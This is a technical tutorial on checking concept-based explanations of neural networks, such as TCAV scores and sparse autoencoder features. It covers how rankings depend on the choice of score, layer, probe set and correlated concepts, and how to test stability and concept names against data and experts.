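# Checking concept rankings from explanation methods against experts, other analyses and users

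## What a concept ranking says and what can be checked about it

A concept ranking explains a machine learning model with an ordered list of concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "stripes" in a photograph, "work experience" in a CV, or "microaneurysms" (tiny bulges in blood vessels) in an image of the retina. An explanation method orders the concepts by an importance score, a number it computes for each concept, given a model, one of its outputs and a set of inputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers mean little to people, so a short list of familiar words is appealing.

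Heatmaps, an older form of explanation for image models, mark the pixels that mattered to an output. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out that these maps show where the important features are but not which high-level concepts the model uses. Concept-based methods try to identify those concepts. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) distinguish post-hoc methods, which analysts apply to a finished model, from models that represent concepts explicitly in one of their layers. Either kind can produce a ranking that looks sensible but is wrong.

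### From striped photographs to a ranked list

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for quantifying how much a network relies on a concept. For example, it can quantify how much an image classifier relies on stripes when it labels a photograph "zebra".

The analyst collects a set of photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The sets can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. "Striped" does not have to be one of the network's labels, and the pictures do not have to come from its training data.

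The network then processes each picture up to one chosen layer, $l$, which outputs a list of $m$ numbers. These numbers are the activations, written $f_l(x)$ for a picture $x$, and they define a point in $m$-dimensional space. A linear classifier looks for a flat boundary in that space with the striped pictures on one side and the random ones on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

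Only now do the zebras come in. Let $h_{l,k}$ stand for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to its raw score for class $k$, here "zebra". For each zebra photograph the analyst works out how fast that score changes as the activations move a tiny step along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

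This is a directional derivative. In practice software computes the right-hand form, the gradient of the class score multiplied by the CAV. A positive value means that slightly more "stripedness" at this layer would raise the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which that holds:

$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of photographs } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x)>0}{\text{number of all photographs in } X_k}$$

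If the derivative is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score for stripes is 0.9. The analyst repeats the procedure for "dotted", "zigzagged" and any other concepts they choose to test, then sorts the scores to get a concept ranking for the zebra class.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain each CAV against fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* works through a zebra example with 50 images per concept and ten random sets, in which "striped" and "zigzagged" pass this kind of test and "dotted" fails. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues studied the image network GoogLeNet, the test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer, and "striped" ranked first among the concepts that passed.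 A concept that passes can still change rank when the analyst reruns the method or picks another layer.

### Two scores, two orders

The TCAV score keeps the sign of each derivative and throws away its size, as Kim and colleagues themselves remark. A small constructed example shows how much can hang on that. Suppose the class has five photographs, and two concepts have these derivatives:

- Concept A: 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01
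- Concept B: 0.9, 0.8, −0.1, 0.7, 1.1

Concept A has a positive derivative on all five photographs, so its TCAV score is 1.0. Concept B has a negative derivative on one photograph, so its score is 0.8. A ranks higher by TCAV score, but B ranks higher by mean derivative, which is 0.016 for A and 0.68 for B. Both calculations are correct. The TCAV score measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, and the mean derivative measures how strongly it does so on average. The claim that A is more important than B is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which score is used.

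Captum, a software library for explaining PyTorch models, returns the TCAV score as "sign_count" and the plain mean as "magnitude". But the documentation in the same file defines "magnitude" as the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the sum of the absolute values of all derivatives. On the example above, that formula would give A 1.0 and B 3.5/3.6, about 0.97, so A would be first again. Someone who reads only the documentation will misread the list that the code produces.

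Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *α-TCAV* because they worry that the sign of a derivative close to zero flips too easily between runs. They replace each photograph's yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A derivative near zero then counts as roughly half a vote.

| Score | Concept A | Concept B | First in the list |
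|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score (share positive) | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Mean derivative | 0.016 | 0.68 | B |
| Positive share of total size | 1.0 | 0.97 | A |
| α-TCAV with α = 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | B |

As $\alpha$ grows, the values in the last row move back towards 1.0 and 0.8, and at some point A overtakes B. So the order can depend on a setting even within one formula.

Scores that use the size of the derivatives also depend on the length of the CAV. Kim and colleagues define the CAV as having length one. Doubling its length doubles every derivative and their mean but doesn't change the TCAV score. Captum's TCAV code multiplies the gradients by the classifier's weights without rescaling them, so anyone who sorts concepts by Captum's "magnitude" should compare the vectors' lengths before trusting the order.

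Ranking concepts by TCAV score puts those that count against a class at the bottom of the list, which makes them look unimportant. A concept with a score of 0.05 fails to raise the class score on 95% of the photographs and probably lowers it on most of them. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which compares several importance scores, instead uses the distance from the neutral value, $|q-0.5|/0.5$ for a TCAV score $q$. A score of 0.05 then becomes 0.9 and ranks above a score of 0.8, which becomes 0.6. This order is better for finding harmful influences, provided the list also shows whether each concept raises or lowers the class score.

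### How other methods score concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and then computes its output from them. If the second step is a weighted sum, $y=\sum_i w_i c_i + b$, a concept's score can be read directly from the model, either as the weight $w_i$ or as the contribution $w_i c_i$ on a particular input. "Webbed feet" might have the largest weight for the class "duck" but contribute nothing to the output for a swimming duck whose feet are under water. Both scores are exact only for the last step. They don't show what the "webbed feet" unit responds to in the input, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite several attempts to trace such concepts back to the input that cast doubt on their faithfulness.

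Some methods discover their concepts, and people name them afterwards. The method collects activations from many inputs and rewrites them as mixtures of recurring directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common versions all fit the form $A\approx UV^{\mathsf T}$, where the columns of $V$ are the concepts and $U$ records how much of each concept each input contains. An importance score then measures how the output reacts to changes in $U$, and the methods differ in the change they make:

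- A gradient score uses a tiny change, as TCAV does.
- A deletion score sets one concept's entry to zero and records the drop in the output.
- A variance-based score (the Sobol index, in a method by the name of CRAFT) scales all the concepts up and down at random and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output involves one concept, alone or together with others.

Methods for ranking concepts can disagree, but in the layer just before the output it is clear which to prefer. There, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a concept's contribution is the amount present times its weight. Fel and colleagues proved that four methods, including deletion and "gradient times input", rank concepts optimally in this layer, meaning that no other order does better when concepts are deleted or inserted one by one. The plain gradient, which leaves out the amount present, is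 not one of the four.

Sparse autoencoders extend the same idea to thousands of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built an image classifier that has to compute its output from such features, so that the contributions add up to the class score. In their school bus example, the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of that score. Other rankings of autoencoder features are based on association. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) study a model that sorts news articles. They can rank each feature by the percentage of the articles activating it that the model labels "Sports". This works for their stated purpose of finding features worth looking at, but a feature that merely accompanies sports articles would rank just as high as one the model uses.

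### Presence, influence and the choice of inputs

A concept can be present in the picture and in the network's activations without affecting the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn, where "grass" may do a lot to characterise the activations but contribute nothing to the decision that the dog is a St Bernard. Schnoor and colleagues use the accuracy of the linear classifier behind a CAV to measure whether the network encodes the concept, and the derivatives to measure whether the output is sensitive to it. High classifier accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concept is important to the output.

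How often a feature fires is no better a guide to its causal importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the two in 20 sparse autoencoders. In three of the four designs, features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal (rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10). In the fourth, features that fired often were more likely to be causal (+0.74), apparently because its selection rule ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features in many contexts where they were active in the language model Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the output changed. Few features had the same effect in every context, so even a carefully computed single score per feature averages over different effects.

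A concept can also have influence when it isn't present. The derivative measures how the model's output would change if a little of the concept were added, so it can be large for photographs that contain none of it.

A local ranking covers one input, while a global ranking, as *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, covers the whole distribution of the data. In practice "global" often means a class, and someone has to choose how to merge many local scores into one. *ConEx* (2026) averages the scores over the images of a class, while *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum over the inputs that the model assigns to the class. Suppose a concept C scores 2.0 on one of the five photographs above and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.4, below B's 0.68, but its maximum is 2.0, above B's 1.1. Averaging gives a low rank to a concept that decides only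 a few unusual cases, and for a medical or legal model those may be the cases that matter.

When Fel and colleagues looked at individual images of lemons, the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of them. In a smaller group, the top concept was "pile of round, yellow objects", and the model classified only 40% of those images correctly. A single list for the class would have shown the peel but given little sign of this low accuracy.

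The output being explained needs to be specified as carefully as the inputs. The concepts that explain why a model chose "beagle" may not explain why it chose "beagle" over "foxhound", because the two breeds share most of the features that make them look like dogs. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) ranks concepts by their effect on the gap between two class scores. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing concepts in that order moved the gap in the predicted direction more than removing them at random did.

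Anyone checking a ranking should first record the model and layer, the output or pair of outputs, the score, the rule for merging inputs, and the probe set (the inputs used to define the concepts and compute the scores). If two rankings differ in any of these, they may conflict without either being wrong.

### Faithful or merely plausible

A concept ranking can look reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the model did not use, and the paper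 suggests this may be the worst case.

They advise that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against using correct answers to the task, since the explanation has to hold for the model's mistakes as well. They say that explanations from models that are supposed to be interpretable by design, such as concept bottleneck models, have to pass the same tests.

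An explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail somewhere, and one counterexample proves little. A user needs to know whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. There is a fairly natural way to grade this for ranked lists. Toker and colleagues adopt a condition from earlier work, that a faithful explanation ranks one concept above another if and only if its causal effect on the model is larger. This causal effect is the intervention effect, the change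 in the output when somebody adds, removes or alters a concept and holds everything else fixed. One can then count how often the ranking matches the order of these effects.

### Three questions and three comparisons

A skin lesion classifier might learn to react to the ink marks surgeons draw beside suspicious moles. The ink is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't proper evidence for it. If one explanation method ranks "ink mark" first and another ranks "irregular border" first, dermatologists would prefer the second ranking, even though the first correctly describes what the classifier relies on.

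A concept ranking is faithful if it describes the model, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model. Other explanation methods provide some evidence, though they may share a flaw with the method being checked. Stronger evidence comes from changing the concept and observing the output, or from testing the method on a model set up in advance to rely on known concepts, as Kim and colleagues did with captioned images.

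Whether the model relies on evidence that specialists accept is a question about the model's quality. It can be checked by comparing the concept ranking with an expert reference ranking, in which specialists order the same concepts. What the comparison means depends on the previous question, whether the concept ranking describes the model accurately. If the dermatologists disagree with a ranking that nobody has tested, the fault may lie in the classifier or in the explanation method, and their disagreement alone is not enough to tell which. If other evidence supports the ranking, disagreement can help explain the model's errors. Kim and colleagues, for example, traced a diabetic retinopathy model's overestimates of mild disease to a sign that belongs to a more severe grade.

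Whether the list helps a person understand the model also depends on the person. A clinician may learn nothing from a faithful ranking of forty features with obscure names. Researchers usually compare people who have seen the explanations with people who have not. The usual task is forward simulation, in which both groups predict the model's output on new inputs, whether or not that output is correct. A test that instead counts how often users reach the correct diagnosis can reward the punctuation trick.

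## Checking that the ranking is stable and the concepts are correctly named

Some faults in a concept ranking are easy to find. The order may change when the analyst runs the method again, or a concept's name may not fit what the method measured. The analyst should rule out both before asking other people to check the ranking.

### Rerunning the method

A TCAV ranking can vary by chance with the choice of concept pictures, the random pictures they are contrasted with, and the class photographs used to compute the score. Analysts often vary only the random pictures. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept pictures and a different random set. The spread of results across such reruns shows how much the random pictures matter, but not how much the results would change with different concept pictures, such as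 another set of striped images.

A bootstrap covers all three sources. In each rerun the analyst draws a new sample, with replacement, from each set of pictures, retrains the CAVs, scores every concept and sorts the list. After 200 reruns each concept has 200 ranks, and the middle 95% of them form an interval. The intervals might be 1 to 2 for "striped", 1 to 3 for "zigzagged" and 3 to 17 for "dotted". It also helps to count how often a concept ranks above its neighbour. If "striped" ranks above "zigzagged" in only 60% of the reruns, the list should show them as tied.

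The number of concept images needed depends on how the CAV will be used. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an image search tool for pathologists with sliders based on CAVs. A CAV from 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one from all the labelled images for that concept, which means the two vectors were about 26 degrees apart. That is close enough for a slider, which only has to shift the search results in roughly the right direction, but it is less reassuring for a ranking. A 26-degree change in the CAV can change the sign of the derivative for any photograph whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to it.

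Using more pictures makes the CAV more stable, but doesn't always stabilize the TCAV score. Schnoor and colleagues treat the derivative for one photograph as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of pictures behind the CAV. The photograph then counts as positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$. This probability approaches 1 as $N$ grows if the concept raises the class score ($\mu > 0$), but stays at one half however large $N$ is if the concept is neutral ($\mu = 0$). Averaging over the photographs of a class helps only to a limited extent, because they all share one CAV and a small change in its direction can flip the sign of many derivatives at once. A neutral concept can therefore score high in one run and low in the next.

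Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redraws of the pictures at each of three sample sizes. The variance of the class scores fell as the samples grew, but generally more slowly than the variance of the CAVs. The standard TCAV score varied most of the four scores they compared. Their smoothed scores ranked the concepts in nearly the same order as the older scores they were designed to match, with rank correlations close to one. But these correlations compare different formulas on the same task, so they are not evidence that either formula would give the same order after a redraw.

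The usual remedy for an unsteady score is to split the pictures into batches, train a CAV on each and average the scores. The average is steadier, but each CAV is trained on fewer pictures, which pulls the average towards the neutral 0.5 and makes a real influence look weaker. For example, if $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$ is 2 for the full collection, one CAV gives a positive result with probability 0.98. With five batches, the probability for each CAV falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{5})$, or 0.81. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the pictures and estimating its uncertainty from the same data.

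### What a significance test on reruns can show

Nicolson and colleagues test each concept by comparing its 30 scores with the scores of random CAVs, which separate one set of random pictures from another. They use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two means by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar q_C-\bar q_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/R_C+s_R^2/R_R}}$$

Here $\bar q_C$ and $\bar q_R$ are the mean TCAV scores for the concept and for the random CAVs, $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations across reruns, and $R_C$ and $R_R$ are the numbers of reruns. The test's weak point is that the analyst chooses $R_C$ and $R_R$.

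Suppose a concept has a mean score of 0.52, the random CAVs have a mean of 0.50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 30 reruns each, the standard error is 0.026, $t$ is about 0.8 and the p-value is about 0.44. With 500 reruns each, the standard error is 0.006, $t$ is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002. The concept is now "significant", although its influence is as small as before and the analyst has only added reruns, not new pictures of stripes or zebras.

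The test checks whether these particular concept pictures give a different average score from random ones. If the striped pictures all happen to have green backgrounds, more reruns will make the analyst more confident in the result without showing whether it comes from the stripes or the backgrounds. Nicolson and colleagues build the random CAVs from pairs of random sets. Thirty sets yield 435 pairs, but each set appears in 29 of them, so treating the 435 scores as independent observations gives a standard error that is too small.

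It is better to report the difference itself, here 0.02, with the bootstrap interval, and to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Passing the test also doesn't establish a concept's rank.

Testing many concepts also raises the chance of false positives. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, made 18 comparisons in a study of medical text search. They note that 18 uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level give a 60% chance of at least one false positive, since $1-0.95^{18}\approx 0.60$, and they report confidence intervals instead. An analyst who tests 100 concepts in five layers runs 500 tests. Even at the stricter 0.01 level, which Nicolson and colleagues use, about five would pass if the model used none of the concepts.

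The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.0001 for 500 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass, which suits a list that somebody will check further. With enough reruns, the p-value of even a trivial difference will fall below any threshold, and neither correction prevents this.

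### Repeating the ranking in other layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, but people read the ranking as a statement about the whole model. To see how often the layer matters, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score. For one concept and one class, the score is $|2(p-0.5)|$, where $p$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs. With four layers, the consistency score is 1 if the direction of the influence is the same in all of them, 0.5 if it differs in one, and 0 if the layers split evenly.

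They computed it for an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for a small network trained on Elements, their set of synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Layers split evenly (score 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The layers usually agree on the direction, but they disagree considerably for roughly one in seven to one in four combinations of concept and class. These figures measure only the direction, so concepts can change rank throughout the list even when every consistency score is 1.

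Layers can conflict even when the concept is detected accurately in each of them. In the ImageNet model, a linear classifier recognised "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet the test in a late layer indicated that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while tests in earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes. In a melanoma classifier that Nicolson and colleagues trained, "ruler" (a measuring scale in the photograph) had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in a later layer. The accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, too little to justify trusting one over the other.

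There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Adding $v_1$ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding $v_2$ in the later one only if $f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$ for every possible $a$. Most networks contain a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this is enough to break the condition. Adding 1 to a unit at 2 raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to a unit at −3 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs from different layers capture different components of a concept, so conflicting scores could both be right. The analyst should therefore report one ranking per layer and mark the concepts whose direction changes between layers, because an average over layers would hide these changes.

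A layer is a poor choice for the TCAV score if the class score is just a weighted sum of its outputs. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so its component along a given CAV always has the same sign. Each CAV therefore scores exactly 0 or 1, and a single run gives a list full of ties. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

### Changing the probe set

Resampling a collection of pictures cannot reveal a bias that runs through the whole collection. For that the analyst needs a second collection. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One of their methods fits a weighted sum of concepts to the classifier's predictions and ranks the concepts by weight. These were the top concepts for three scenes:

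| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The classifier was the same in both columns, but "bed" is almost the only concept that appears in both. A second method, which labels individual units of the network with concepts, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels with the two datasets. It labelled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

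CAVs did no better. For 32 concepts, the vector from one collection had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the vector for the same concept from the other, which is close to what two unrelated directions would show. Both sets of vectors still recognised their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. (The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random picture with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.) Good recognition therefore does little to determine the direction of the CAV, and the derivatives depend on that direction.

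Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' content are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They advise using a probe set that resembles the model's training data. If a concept hardly occurs in the probe set, its importance is unknown rather than low. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* for reporting that uncertainty with the score.

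The mix of classes in a probe set matters too. Some bird species have a given attribute far more often than others, so pictures with and without it also differ in species. Schnoor and colleagues compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, then averaged the results. The share of photographs with a positive derivative could differ considerably from the share in the pooled pictures.

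The images without the concept need to be chosen as carefully as those with it. In the melanoma study, Nicolson and colleagues first used random skin images as the contrast, and the CAVs for clinical signs such as "irregular streaks" were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they used images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign altogether. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" then resembled the one for "irregular vascular structures" more than any other. Because both had the same contrast set, the vectors may have captured the presence of vascular structures and little about their regularity. The TCAV scores had looked convincing, since many were stable across layers and the irregular signs counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that they could not interpret the scores.

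Cai and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Pathologists who moved the "fused glands" slider to the negative side expected to see separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. The team retrained such CAVs with the opposing concept as the contrast. "Fused glands as opposed to separate glands" is a different concept from "fused glands as opposed to anything else", so the label in the ranked list should specify the contrast.

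Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked how hard the concepts are to learn, and found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder for networks to learn than the class they explain. In one case "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door" explained "bathroom", and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". This makes it doubtful that the model recognises the objects first and infers the room from them. However, they measured difficulty on features from a different network, so the result doesn't settle what the scene classifier does.

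### Concepts that share or steal credit

When concepts occur together, an explanation method can credit one with the importance of another. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with Elements, a dataset in which they could control which properties occurred together. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In another, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each version and examined which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles".

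With the balanced data, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but "red" scored high as well with the altered data. The network was almost certainly not using colour, since it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. "Red" scored high because its CAV partly represented "triangle".

For example, suppose that "pure red" and "pure triangle" are perpendicular directions, and that the class score rises by 0.5 per unit along "pure triangle" and doesn't change along "pure red". If the CAV labelled "red" is 0.6 times the pure red direction plus 0.8 times the pure triangle direction, the class score's derivative along it is $0.6\times 0+0.8\times 0.5=0.4$. If this holds for every photograph, all the derivatives are positive and "red" gets a TCAV score of 1.0, the same as "triangle".

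A table of cosine similarities between all the CAVs reveals such pairs. In a third version of the data, red and triangle always occurred together, and their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. No ranking can separate the two concepts on such data, so the analyst has to find or make pictures of blue triangles. Strongly negative similarities are also informative. The CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

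Methods that fit weights can make the opposite error. Suppose an output depends on "long beak" with a weight of 1.0, and the list also contains "long bill", which nearly always appears in the same pictures. The fit may give each a weight of 0.5, which ranks both below "webbed feet" at 0.7. A fit that favours short lists may instead give the whole weight to one of the pair, and a new sample can change which one. The remedy is to merge the two or remove one, then check how far the remaining concept rises.

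A concept ranking becomes less reliable as more irrelevant concepts are included. Piratla and colleagues analysed a case in which one concept fully determines the output and the rest are irrelevant but noisy. Each irrelevant concept has some chance of scoring higher than the true one. If that chance is 2%, the true concept comes first with probability $0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$ among ten irrelevant concepts and $0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$ among a hundred. They proved that, for a standard linear fit, this probability falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added, and proposed a method that shrinks the scores of noisily measured concepts towards zero.

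### How a true concept sinks down the list

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) simulated the combined effect of poor detection and misleading concepts in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. They study classifiers for tissue slides, using a list of 989 concepts. In the simulation, one true concept distinguished two classes of slides. Some spurious concepts also differed between the classes, with an AUROC of about 0.7 each, and the remaining concepts were noise. The team trained a classifier on the concept scores and recorded the true concept's rank, repeating this 100 times for each setting.

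They summarised the outcome with the mean reciprocal rank, which counts first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. When the detector recognised the true concept with an AUROC of 0.75 and there were at least 15 spurious concepts, the mean was 0.3 or lower, so the true concept came first in at most 30% of the repetitions.

These conditions can occur in practice. For 200 concepts in kidney tissue, Lazard and colleagues scored images by how closely they matched each concept's name in a model trained on images and text. The average AUROC for the right concept was 0.731. But for each concept's images, an average of 83 concepts in the list also reached an AUROC of 0.65 or more, and for 63 of the 200 concepts the number was over 100. For example, images of "clear cytoplasm" also matched "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds", an unrelated feature of skin cells.

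The team then made the concepts compete, so that only about 25 could be active for any image. The average number of responding concepts fell from 83 to 1.9, and the AUROC for the right concept fell from 0.731 to 0.582. But the explanations improved greatly. A language model scored them against reference descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations from the full set of scores reached 0.11, hardly better than the 0.09 for randomly chosen concepts, while those from the competing concepts reached 0.47. An analyst who looked only at how well each concept detects its own examples, and not at how many other concepts respond to them, would have preferred the worse method.

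### Testing the names

A concept with a stable score can still have the wrong name. The simplest check is to look at the inputs that activate the concept most strongly, some that activate it weakly and some that don't activate it, because the strongest examples alone tend to make any name look good.

A stricter test is to have people predict from a feature's name whether it will be active. Bouchacourt and Brison, at the health technology company Doctolib, trained a sparse autoencoder on medical texts. A language model named and described each feature from passages and search queries that activated it strongly and a few passages that did not. Five medical experts then read a description and a passage, and judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. They judged 30 pairs of features and passages, and the feature was active in 15 of them. The experts' average judgement was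 right for 27 of the 30 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activation. The three errors were all missed activations.

This result is good, but the selection was favourable because the 30 features came from the 60 that had scored best for interpretability. With only 30 passages, the data would also fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 98%. In a wider automated test, a language model's predictions gave a correlation of 0.44 on texts from the same collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections, so names that fit one body of text may fit another less well. Anyone who validates a ranking should test its top features, whether or not they are easy to interpret, and leave out all passages used to name them, as Bouchacourt and Brison did in the automated test.

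The passages without activation should include near misses. For a feature named "kidney stones", a text about kidney disease is a harder test than one about asthma. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, a feature named "pandemic impact" was active for a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The feature probably responds to impact more generally, so its name is too narrow.

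In a blind naming test, Cai and colleagues showed a pathologist the images that each CAV brought up, without the concept's name, and asked what the CAV captured. The pathologist named most of the concepts correctly and added nothing else. For "fused glands", however, the pathologist also named three other concepts, two of them biologically related to it. These had not shown up in an easier test, where other pathologists rated how much of the intended concept the images contained, and moving the slider increased it in 99% of cases. Such ratings can confirm that the intended concept is present, but an open question is needed to find any others. Cai and colleagues asked only one pathologist, and a validation should include several.

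### Is the top concept in the picture?

If a list gives "white throat" as the main reason for a classification, one can check by looking at the bird's throat. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, did this for bird photographs labelled with 112 concepts. They studied post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use CAVs to add a concept layer to a trained network. For each photograph, they ranked the concepts by their contribution to the output.

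The top concept was present in 55.4% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and in 49.3% of all test photographs. For the top five concepts, the figures were 45.8% and 41.2%. "White throat" was the top concept for an American redstart with a clearly black throat.

An absent concept can correctly rank at the top, because a negative value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. For example, the absence of a white throat may have counted in favour of "redstart". But a reader who sees only "white throat" will think the bird has one, so the list should say "no white throat" in such cases, and the analyst should then repeat the check. The 55% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen concept would be present. Ranking by the concept's value alone raised the share to about 85%, but that ranking ignores the weights, so it no longer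 shows what drives the output.

A concept can also be present in an image while the model responds to a different part of it. Aysel and colleagues marked the twelfth of each image where the top concept was most active and checked whether this region contained the centre of the correct body part. It did in 13.3% of cases, compared with 8.3% expected for a randomly placed region of the same size. When they marked half of each image, it did in 59% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

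Nicolson and colleagues offer a similar check for CAVs in many image networks that needs no labelled positions. The activations form a grid that corresponds roughly to places in the image, so one can plot how much each place contributes to the CAV's length. In the melanoma model, the CAV for "dark corners" was strongest in the corners in the earlier layers, as expected. The CAV for "dark borders" was strong only along the top edge, which suggested that it represented the other borders poorly.

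### When to stop and repair the ranking

None of these checks has an agreed pass mark, so the analyst should set one before seeing the results. Any of the following is reason enough to repair the list before comparing it with anything else:

- The rank intervals of the leading concepts reach far down the list. Collect more pictures, or report groups of tied concepts.
- A leading concept changes direction between layers and nothing favours one layer over another. Make no claim about its influence.
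- The classifier behind a CAV does little better than guessing on new pictures. Drop the concept or find better examples.
- A second, equally suitable probe set replaces most of the leading concepts.
- A concept's vector is closest to that of its opposite, or nearly identical to that of a neighbour. Change the contrast pictures or merge the two.
- People cannot predict activation from the name, or blind namers keep describing something else. Rename the concept and test the new name on new inputs.
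- The top concept is missing from many of the inputs it is meant to explain, and the list doesn't say that its absence counts.

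## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Once a ranking is stable and its concepts are correctly named, the analyst can compare it with another ranking of the same concepts. Several formulas measure their agreement as one number, and the same two lists can seem to agree much more under one formula than under another.

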